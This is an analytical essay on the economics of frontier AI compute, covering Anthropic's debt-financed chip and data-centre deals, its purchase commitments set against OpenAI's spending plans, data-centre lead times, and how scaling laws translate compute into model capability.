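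The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs and Broadcom produces. Anthropic first agreed to lease racks of them for five years. The arrangers used a special-purpose company called AI XPV Platform, which exists only for this deal. It borrows from investors to buy the racks and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent covers the interest and repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

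Lenders led by funds managed by Apollo, alongside Blackstone and several global banks, committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. They release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never far exceeds the value of the equipment that secures it.

Using a separate company lets the lenders see exactly which rent and racks back their loans, without having to sort out claims from Anthropic's other creditors. It also lets Broadcom guarantee a defined part of the debt without borrowing anything itself.

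The debt comes in three tranches, or classes, with different rights to repayment.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom pays whatever they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Since these lenders provide $30 billion in total, they would lose money only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion or Broadcom could not pay. The B lenders get whatever is left, which may be nothing.

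Lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more for tranche B than for A2, or about $660 million a year on a loan the size of A2. Epoch AI treats this difference as an upper bound on what the guarantee is worth to investors, because B lenders are also later in line for repayment. That bound is reasonable for a small loan, but only $4.5 billion was lent without a guarantee, and there is no way to know what rate, if any, would have attracted the other $30 billion.

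The arrangement for the buildings is similar. At five sites, project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Each project company owns its building and rents it to Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, which supplies Anthropic. Google promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

At Lake Mariner, the best-documented site, the developer TeraWulf must finish the buildings before Fluidstack starts paying rent under a ten-year lease. Google's promise, for which it received rights to buy TeraWulf shares, takes effect only when the lease begins. The lenders get 7.75%, two points more than the A2 lenders, probably because they bear the risk of construction delays before any rent is due.

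The loans come to about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, roughly three quarters of the $14 billion in Epoch AI's model for a building and its equipment, so the developers presumably also put in their own money. Borrowing was about $13 billion per gigawatt at two of the sites and about $8 billion at the other three. Either construction costs differ a lot or lenders were willing to cover more of them at some sites.

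Anthropic has since repeated the chip deal on a larger scale. In October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease it to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, a summary of Fortune's reporting. Under its guarantee, Broadcom pays the difference if the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt. For example, if the new company owed $40 billion and sold the equipment for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Broadcom guaranteed 87% of the debt in the earlier deal. Lenders therefore accepted less protection on a deal nearly twice the size, which is better evidence of their willingness to lend than the first deal was.

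### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay

The special-purpose companies owe the debt in these deals, and Anthropic pays them rent, which counts among its purchase commitments. In its amended share-sale filing of November 10, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The figure had been $895.4 billion eight days earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reported that the total excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031.

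The table combines Infobae's amounts with the contract terms that Tom's Hardware took from the October version of the filing.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161 billion | Five years from delivery | Only on default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
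| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Rarely, but it pays only for capacity it receives |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda cannot secure its site |

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay and come to at least $276 billion. The Amazon contract has a true-up clause, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains. If Anthropic had bought only $90 billion of the promised $110 billion in services by April 2036, it would owe Amazon the remaining $20 billion and get no services for it. Adding the Broadcom leases, which Anthropic also can't cancel, brings the total to about $437 billion, or nearly half of all its commitments.

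A broader count puts the firm share higher, at 76%. Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits, which leaves $682 billion firm. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* found a similar share in September. It reported that Anthropic could not cancel, or had to pay regardless of use, about 80% of a smaller total covering six partners.

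The payments rise steeply and then fall. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. On the slightly earlier figures, $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year from October 2027. The other half is due from 2031 to 2045 and averages about $30 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, so the $70.7 billion roughly equals a year of revenue at that pace.

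Anthropic held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then received about $91.6 billion, before fees, from its share sale in November and $26 billion from shares it sold privately to suppliers (Anthropic, 2026). If it spent all of this money, about $250 billion, only on these commitments and had no revenue, the money would last until about spring 2029.

With these contracts, Anthropic is betting on demand for computing in general, not on scaling in particular. It can use the same racks to train a bigger model, answer customers or run teams of agents, and it would owe the same rent if it decided that elaborate systems built on smaller models were the better investment. A start-up that builds an orchestration layer on a rented model makes no comparable commitment and can usually stop paying when it likes.

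OpenAI's spending is hard to compare with Anthropic's because OpenAI's figures are plans rather than commitments. In July, OpenAI's presentation to investors put its total to 2030 at $856 billion. The same month, Hess (2026) reported a figure of $750 billion by 2030 in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, and 鲍 and 张 found the lower figure still in use in September. The two figures may count different things as infrastructure. On either figure, OpenAI plans to spend much more by 2030 than the $447.5 billion Anthropic has already committed for roughly the same period. Anthropic will surely sign more contracts before then, so this comparison probably overstates the difference in how much the two companies intend to spend.

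OpenAI has already signed contracts for part of its plan. It has agreed to spend $138 billion with Amazon over eight years and $250 billion with Microsoft on an undisclosed schedule, according to 鲍 and 张. It has also signed for 6 gigawatts of capacity from Oracle, most of it still in development. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost about $228 billion to build, four times Oracle's capital expenditure last year.

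OpenAI expects customers to pay for most of this. The July presentation projected that it would burn $278 billion in cash, less than it had projected earlier, Stan reported. If that covers the same five years as the $856 billion, revenue would have to pay for at least two thirds of the compute and all other costs. More recent numbers are consistent with that. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, when it hopes to triple its revenue to $105 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). That would leave $193 billion for the following three years, or about $64 billion a year, so annual cash burn would rise after 2027.

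### Is money the limit?

Epoch AI concluded in August, from Anthropic's case, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Investors had lent nearly $50 billion for the company when it had little revenue, and that revenue had since grown fivefold, to more than $47 billion a year by May. Events since August mostly support the conclusion. The October deal was larger, despite a thinner guarantee. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, so Microsoft, at least, ran short of buildings before it ran short of money. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said supply met only about 70% of demand.

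Epoch AI's test case, however, was a favourable one, because Anthropic's revenue was then growing faster than any other developer's. Investors have been less generous to OpenAI. It had hoped to raise $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and is now working on $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian report that cites The Information. That is still a very large sum for a company with such heavy losses, but the reduction suggests that the supply of capital is related to a company's results.

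In these deals, the same company can be an investor, a supplier and a reseller. Critics call it circular financing when a supplier gives a customer money that the customer then spends on the supplier's products. For example, Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, can invest another $20 billion and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic also earned 48% of its revenue through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services sell Claude to their customers.

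Broadcom's financing arrangement with Anthropic is more circular. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic can pay some of its quarterly rent by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, loans that Broadcom can turn into shares. The notes cost Anthropic 9% a year, or 13% if it misses revenue targets. Lenders pay Broadcom for the racks upfront, and Broadcom can lend Anthropic the rent that repays them. Epoch AI expects a record of on-time payments to make later deals easier to finance. If Anthropic uses the notes heavily, lenders will learn more from that record about Broadcom's finances than about Anthropic's.

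The suppliers' own money is still a modest part of the total. Broadcom, Google and Amazon could provide $77 billion in financing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Adding the $26 billion of shares that suppliers bought in November brings the total to $103 billion, about a ninth of Anthropic's commitments. Most of the rest has to come from Claude's paying customers. But 79% of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much they use, so it could fall within weeks, while Anthropic would still owe rent for years.

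Suppose Anthropic stopped paying two years into the $34.5 billion deal. Assume, for simplicity, that the racks cost as much as the loans, that the lenders advanced everything at the start, and that Anthropic had repaid two fifths of each tranche. The special-purpose company would still owe $18 billion to the A1 and A2 lenders and $2.7 billion to the B lenders. If the racks lost 28% of their value each year, the rate Cottier and colleagues used for AI chips, they would sell for $17.9 billion and Broadcom would owe about $0.1 billion. If a slump in AI halved that price, Broadcom would owe about $9 billion. In both cases, the B lenders would lose everything they were still owed.

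The slump is the more likely of the two, because Anthropic is one of the largest users of these chips and its failure would put many of them on the market at once. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA thinks TPUs are harder to lease again than Nvidia's chips, since fewer companies can use them. Broadcom would also be selling fewer new chips. Its guarantees on the two deals and the convertible notes add up to as much as $114 billion, although they would probably not all reach their limits at the same time. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, makes the general point that supplier guarantees can lower the risk for each lender while concentrating it in the financial system.

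Google's position is more comfortable. Even if it had to cover all $15.2 billion of the building loans, that would be less than a third of its third-quarter capital spending.

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would take nearly $700 billion of debt, and guarantees on the same terms would come to about $600 billion. Broadcom is unlikely to guarantee that much, so lenders would have to accept more of the risk, as they began to do in October. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore looks sound for 2026 and probably for 2027, since most of the money for those years is already in place. After that, it depends on lenders staying confident in a handful of companies whose finances would rise or fall together. If lenders pulled back, Anthropic could drop the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice and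 save about $3.1 billion a month, but it would still owe about three quarters of its total commitments.

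## How far ahead must computing power be ordered?

Anthropic signed many of its contracts years before it will need the machines, because nobody can supply a gigawatt of computing power on request. A developer betting on scaling therefore has to forecast how much computing power its customers and researchers will want in a year or two, and order that much before it knows whether the forecast is right.

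### From order to release

How far ahead a developer must order computing power depends on the amount. Epoch AI's September 2025 essay *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the wait for different levels of spending.

| Spending on compute | What the developer waits for | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | About 6 months |
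| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

A team that builds an orchestration layer usually faces only the wait in the table's top row. When the essay appeared, Google Cloud customers had to book chips only hours or days ahead. Frontier developers now face several of the waits well down the table at the same time.

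Power is often the slowest part. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, and sites that use the grid also need a connection. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of delays from permits, legal challenges and shortages of chips and equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates America's interstate power markets, ordered six regional grid operators to explain or reform their rules for connecting data centres. Developers can also arrange their own generation. Anthropic reportedly agreed a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators in late September, according to Observer.

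Construction times vary widely. xAI built the first phase of Colossus, with more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days, though a project of that size typically takes about two years. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, planned to bring its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, two years after construction began. Meta expected to finish its Hyperion site, of more than 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project started. The Abilene and Hyperion dates were company schedules as of 2025, and such schedules can slip. Microsoft's suppliers, for example, delivered capacity late this year. But gigawatt sites have several buildings, so a developer can start using the first while builders finish the rest.

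Chips also arrive gradually. Meta once waited six months for 10,000 of them. The racks in Anthropic's first lease of Google-designed chips are due to arrive over just over a year, and the lenders expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027, according to Epoch AI.

During the wait, researchers run experiments on the chips they already have. The final training run comes next, and in the Grok 4 example it took 98 days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that frontier runs were getting about 1.4 times longer each year. At that rate, a 98-day run in 2025 would become a year-long run in 2029, which is about as long as Epoch AI thinks developers will tolerate. Post-training and safety testing follow, and a bad test result can delay the release.

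If the building takes 18 months, the chips are ready when it opens, the training run takes three months, and post-training and testing take another three, the developer gets its first result two years after deciding to spend. Phased construction could shorten that by some months, and a late power connection could easily add a year.

### Do longer waits slow the growth of compute?

Epoch AI argued in its essay that these waits would soon slow the growth of AI computing. Its argument starts from investors' caution about a thousandfold increase in computing, which would cost at least a thousand times as much and bring an unknown return. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers didn't believe it could be done. Epoch AI expected investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting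 products earned, and then decide on the next one.

If developers wait for each result before investing in more computing power, that wait limits how quickly they can scale up. Epoch AI estimated that the time from planning a model to releasing it grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in computing power. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion dollars' worth in about 2030. With the growing delays, Epoch AI put the date at around 2035.

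The gap is five years, even though a trillion dollars is less than two tenfold steps from $15 billion, because the delays accumulate. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale, so if each tenfold increase adds a year of delay, each 2.2-fold step would take about four months longer than the one before. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little over five such steps, or about nine years if the first takes a year. The estimate is sensitive to the assumed delay. Near its end, the essay mentions eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, which would bring the date forward to about 2033.

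Epoch AI considered several ways its forecast of a slowdown could be wrong. Better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's value without waiting for sales. Companies could seek permits before they have funding, or pay to build faster, as xAI did. Developers could also keep their training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two by moving compute from other uses. Epoch AI still expected a slowdown, but said it was less sure how large it would be.

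The predicted slowdown has not happened so far. By the reconstruction above, OpenAI's growth should have fallen to about 1.8-fold in the second year, but OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, and Anthropic's has been growing about fourfold a year. Higher prices explain some of this growth, but the supply of chips has also grown fast. The computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

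The weakest part of the argument was its assumption that investors would wait. Anthropic reserved capacity for 2028 to 2031 before it could know what its 2026 capacity would earn, and lenders financed it. Anthropic also rented existing machines through a series of agreements with SpaceX between May and October. Developers can do this only while others have machines to spare, and they pay more for it. In 2026, long lead times raised Anthropic's costs more than they slowed its growth. A slowdown could still come later, since OpenAI's spending plan implies growth of about 65% a year after 2026.

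### What slower growth would do to progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much such a slowdown would delay AI progress. They measured progress by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

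Their model has two parts. A system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Algorithms, in turn, improve through experiments, which also use compute, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Writing A for algorithmic efficiency and E for experimental compute, the second part is:

> rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ is how strongly extra experiments speed up research, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress settles at a steady rate when the growth in experiments just offsets the rising difficulty, and A then grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, everything in the model grows in proportion to that one total. This gives the forecasting rule:

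> future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

These growth rates are on a logarithmic scale, so half the rate of doubling every seven months (3.3-fold a year) is doubling every 14 months (1.8-fold a year). If the growth rate of research compute halves, the rate of progress on this measure halves too.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this, the claim that time horizon rises with training compute along a power law when the algorithms stay the same. They used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and 95% after they corrected for the larger models having too little training data for their size. The curve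 flattened somewhat at the top, and they estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They did not consider the evidence decisive.

The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own 2025 spending projections, which stay near the old trend until about 2028 and then slow. On that path, agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay at 80% reliability is longer, at seven years, because that horizon starts out shorter and more of its growth falls in the slow period.

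OpenAI's newer plan allows a rough estimate of what the rule implies now. If spending grows 65% a year, research keeps a constant share of it, and a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, compute would grow about 2.1-fold a year. Compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate in OpenAI's past data, so the horizon would double about every 11 months.

The forecast slowdown starts after 2026, so growth in 2026 can't confirm or refute it. Events have cast more doubt on the forecast's assumption that only compute limits algorithmic research, which rules out AI systems speeding up research by doing researchers' work. In February, Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated that coding models made his company 15% to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that by November the company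 was warning investors it might "imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version of the model that includes labour, in which a compute slowdown matters less if the supply of research labour keeps growing. A company can add AI agents far faster than staff, but the agents also need compute, so the delay probably gets shorter but doesn't disappear.

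### How a forecast becomes an order

Data centres take one to two years to build, so in December 2025 Anthropic already had to decide how much computing power it would need in 2027. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and was heading for $8 billion to $10 billion, but Amodei didn't know whether the next year would bring $20 billion or $50 billion. At a New York Times conference that month, he called the range of possible revenue a "cone of uncertainty" because it widens the further ahead one looks, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* (2025).

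Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, has described how the company decides how much compute to order, according to BestHub's *How AI Companies Spending Billions Solve the … Compute Dilemma*. Because small differences in monthly growth compound into very large ones over a year or two, the company considers a range of outcomes instead of a single forecast and works out how much compute each would require. It also reserves a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even when customers want more.

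Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that if Anthropic's annualised revenue of $10 billion kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But he said a company that bought $1 trillion a year of compute in expectation of that growth would go bankrupt even if its revenue reached $800 billion. He was fairly sure that extremely capable AI would arrive within a few years, but much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. Anthropic had therefore bought enough compute for a strong outcome, but too little to serve another year of tenfold growth.

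He also offered a model of profit. A company spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion. The other half goes to research, leaving a profit of $50 billion. The company chooses its total compute in advance, but the split depends on demand. If demand is higher than expected, the company moves compute from research to serving customers, and profit rises. If demand is lower, researchers get more chips than planned and the company may lose money. On his figures, each dollar spent on serving customers brings in three dollars of revenue, so the company breaks even when customers use a third of its compute.

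OpenAI, by contrast, has leaned toward ordering more. Altman argued publicly in November 2025 that having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely danger for the company than having too much. Customers who can't get service go to a competitor, and research can use whatever customers don't. Patel made a similar argument to Amodei, saying that a rival that buys far more may pull ahead, and that almost any amount of compute would be worth having if extremely capable AI is really a few years away. Amodei answered that returns to research compute diminish. In his example, raising research from 50% to 70% of compute makes a model only 1.4 times larger, and the extra $20 billion might earn more elsewhere. He added that the rival might go bankrupt first. At the December conference he had already said that some companies were taking too much risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic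 CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025).

A smaller example shows the effect of lead time. A company has annualised revenue of $10 billion and expects it to grow fourfold a year, reaching $80 billion in 18 months (10 × 4^1.5). It therefore commits to spending $40 billion a year on compute, starting in 18 months.

| What happens | Revenue after 18 months | Compute | Left for all other costs |
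|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold growth, as expected | $80 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Twofold growth | $28 billion | $40 billion | −$12 billion |
| Fourfold growth, starting a year late | $20 billion | $40 billion | −$20 billion |

Twofold growth would be very fast in most industries, but it leaves the company unable to pay for its compute out of revenue, let alone its staff. With a lead time of six months, the company would expect $20 billion in revenue and order $10 billion of compute. Revenue would be $14 billion with twofold growth and $10 billion with the late start, so it could pay for the compute in both cases. If revenue doubles each year instead of quadrupling as forecast, the forecast is too high by a factor of 1.4 after six months, 2.8 after 18 months and 8 after three years.

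One bad order need not bankrupt the company. In both of the unlucky cases, revenue catches up with the $40 billion after two years, and the total shortfall on compute until then is about $3 billion in one and $6 billion in the other. But if the company keeps ordering from the old forecast for another six months, it will owe $80 billion a year at the two-year mark, when its revenue is $40 billion. It should cut orders as soon as growth disappoints, but a few slow months are hard to tell from the start of a slump.

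### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Demand for Claude exceeded the top of Amodei's cone of uncertainty. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the end of May, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. By the end of October it was about $81 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Anthropic had earlier told investors it projected revenue of $70 billion in 2028, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so most of what it ordered in February could not have arrived by May.

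The quarterly accounts show what happened next. The growth rates, revenue per dollar, and first-quarter compute and operating result are calculated from published totals.

| Anthropic, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.3 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
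| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.41 | $2.08 | $1.71 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

The second quarter fits Amodei's model well. Anthropic had less compute than customers wanted, so each dollar of compute earned more and the company made its first operating profit. The profit was $974 million, compared with the $559 million it had told investors to expect. It had also warned them that spending on data centres might bring the losses back.

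In the third quarter, compute spending rose 77% while revenue rose only 47%. Amodei's model doesn't really cover this case, because it treats the amount of compute as fixed once ordered, whereas Anthropic made up its shortfall with its $5 billion of short-term capacity. Underestimating demand had been profitable in the spring, but if the short-term capacity cost 50% more than it would have under a long contract, the company paid about $1.7 billion extra for having ordered too little earlier.

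The operating loss makes the quarter look worse than it was because it includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. On the company's adjusted measure, which also excludes stock pay, operating income rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion while the margin fell from 19% to 15%, The Tribune reported. That four-point drop is a fairer measure of the pressure on margins. The business also generated $6.6 billion of operating cash over the nine months, according to Sacra.

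The cause of the slowdown is less certain. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames several models that users disliked, strong competition from OpenAI and possibly a seasonal dip. Anthropic said that demand still exceeded its supply, which would suggest that a lack of chips also held back revenue. But revenue per dollar of compute stopped rising, so paying customers probably did not fill every new machine at once. Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose by $10 billion in October, after it released a better-received model, Opus 5.5. A developer has to order machines more than a year before it knows how its models will compare with its rivals', and in 2026 that comparison changed within months.

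OpenAI's year went the opposite way. Its quarterly revenue growth slowed to 18% in the spring, which unnerved investors, according to Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026). Revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter and the operating loss widened to $12.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. OpenAI appeared to have bought computing power too early. In the third quarter, though, revenue rose by about half to $10 billion, slightly faster than Anthropic's, while costs rose only about a tenth. Having capacity in place may have helped OpenAI take on the new business, as Altman had bet it would. The company still lost more than it earned, and a better model would explain the growth just as well.

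Anthropic already owes $70.7 billion under its commitments for the year to September 2027, and its annualised revenue at the start of that year was $71 billion. If revenue grows fourfold over the year, it will total about $154 billion, and the commitments will equal 46% of it, close to the proportion in the worked example. If revenue doubles, it will total about $102 billion, and the commitments will equal 69%. With no growth, they would equal nearly all of it. Any short-term compute would be an additional expense. Anthropic has enough cash to survive a bad year, but it would be placing its orders for 2028 and 2029 during that year.

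## How predictable are the results of scaling?

AI developers order hardware based on a four-step forecast. More computing power lowers a model's prediction error, lower error makes the model better at useful work, better models bring in revenue, and the revenue lasts long enough to repay the investment. Developers can forecast the first step quite accurately. Each later step is less certain than the one before it, and the last depends largely on what competitors do.

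### From compute to prediction error

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to trial runs, that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or training compute. The simplest version is:

> L = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the error (researchers call it the loss), C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from small models. The larger α is, the faster the error falls as compute grows. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated α at about 0.05. At that value, a developer would need about eight times as much compute to cut the error by 10% ((1 ÷ 0.9)^(1 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 8). A second 10% cut would take about 68 times the original compute, and halving the error would take about a million times as much.

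Scaling brings poor returns, but a model's loss (its prediction error) falls along a smooth curve, so a developer can train a series of small models, fit the curve to their results and estimate the loss of a model too expensive to try out. In the best-known test, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute ("GPT-4 Technical Report", 2023).

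Kaplan and colleagues were less accurate about how to divide compute between model size and training text. They estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found instead that size and text should grow in roughly equal proportion, about 3.2 times each. To test this, they built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used about the same compute but had four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large each update to the weights is. Kaplan and colleagues had not matched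 it to the length of each run.

The Chinchilla formula also separates error that a developer can remove from error that nobody can, because some text is simply unpredictable:

> L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla, the total error comes to about 1.94, of which 1.69 is unavoidable and 0.25 is removable. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), the removable part halves with every 90-fold increase in compute, if the developer divides the compute optimally between parameters and training tokens. The millionfold increase in Kaplan and colleagues' formula halves the total error, which is a much larger quantity. Starting from Chinchilla, 90 times the compute would lower the total error by about 6%, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' formula implies 20%.

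The choice between these formulas hardly matters for a model a few times larger than the last one, but it matters a good deal for a plan that runs to 2030. Determining which formula is right would require data from training runs that nobody has funded yet.

### From error to useful skill

Neither formula predicts whether a model can repair a program or draft a contract, because loss is an average over every token of ordinary text, and most of that text has nothing to do with the task a customer wants done.

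Fogelson and colleagues show how a steady fall in loss can turn into uneven gains in skill. Suppose a model must get T tokens right in a row to answer a question, and let L now stand for the removable error per token. The model gets one token right with a probability of about e^(−L), and all T tokens right with a probability of e^(−LT). With 500 tokens and an error of 0.002, it succeeds 37% of the time. Halving the error raises this to 61%, and two further halvings raise it to 78% and then 88%. On the Chinchilla figures, each halving takes 90 times as much compute as the one before, and it raises the success rate by less.

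The same curve is also nearly flat at the bottom, so a training run that halves the error may raise a benchmark score from 0.01% to 1% or from 30% to 55%. The sketch ignores the ability of real models to correct earlier mistakes, but it does reproduce the S-shaped curves that researchers find when they plot benchmark scores against the logarithm of compute. Developers can't use it for planning because nobody knows T for each task.

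OpenAI could forecast some of GPT-4's skills but not others. It predicted the pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Another test asked models to judge a past bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Among smaller models, scores on this test had fallen as size increased, but GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed the trend. Reinforcement learning has since made such forecasts harder, because it trains a model to pass a checker instead of to predict text, and the scaling laws for loss don't cover it.

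Training compute and model capability are only loosely connected across developers. Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and lists it beside its estimates of training compute.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0×10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10²⁵ | 150 |
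| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8×10²⁴ | 148 |

Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. Epoch AI labels both compute figures speculative. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, matched their scores half a year later with about one-ninetieth of Grok 4's compute. Under the pricing assumptions that put Grok 4's final run at $940 million, Kimi K2.5's would have cost about $11 million.

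xAI didn't necessarily waste its money. A follower can copy published methods and avoid experiments others have already run. Within a family of models that share training methods, skill rises fairly regularly with compute, as Whitfill and colleagues found for Llama and Qwen. A developer can therefore predict with some confidence that a larger version of its own model will be better, but not that it will be better than a rival's smaller one.

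### Models that disappointed

GPT-4.5 met its technical target but failed as a product. OpenAI had aimed for ten times GPT-4's effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power, and its researchers later said they had reached it. The company released the model in February 2025 and charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Less than two months later, it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July, saying the much cheaper GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many of the things developers needed.

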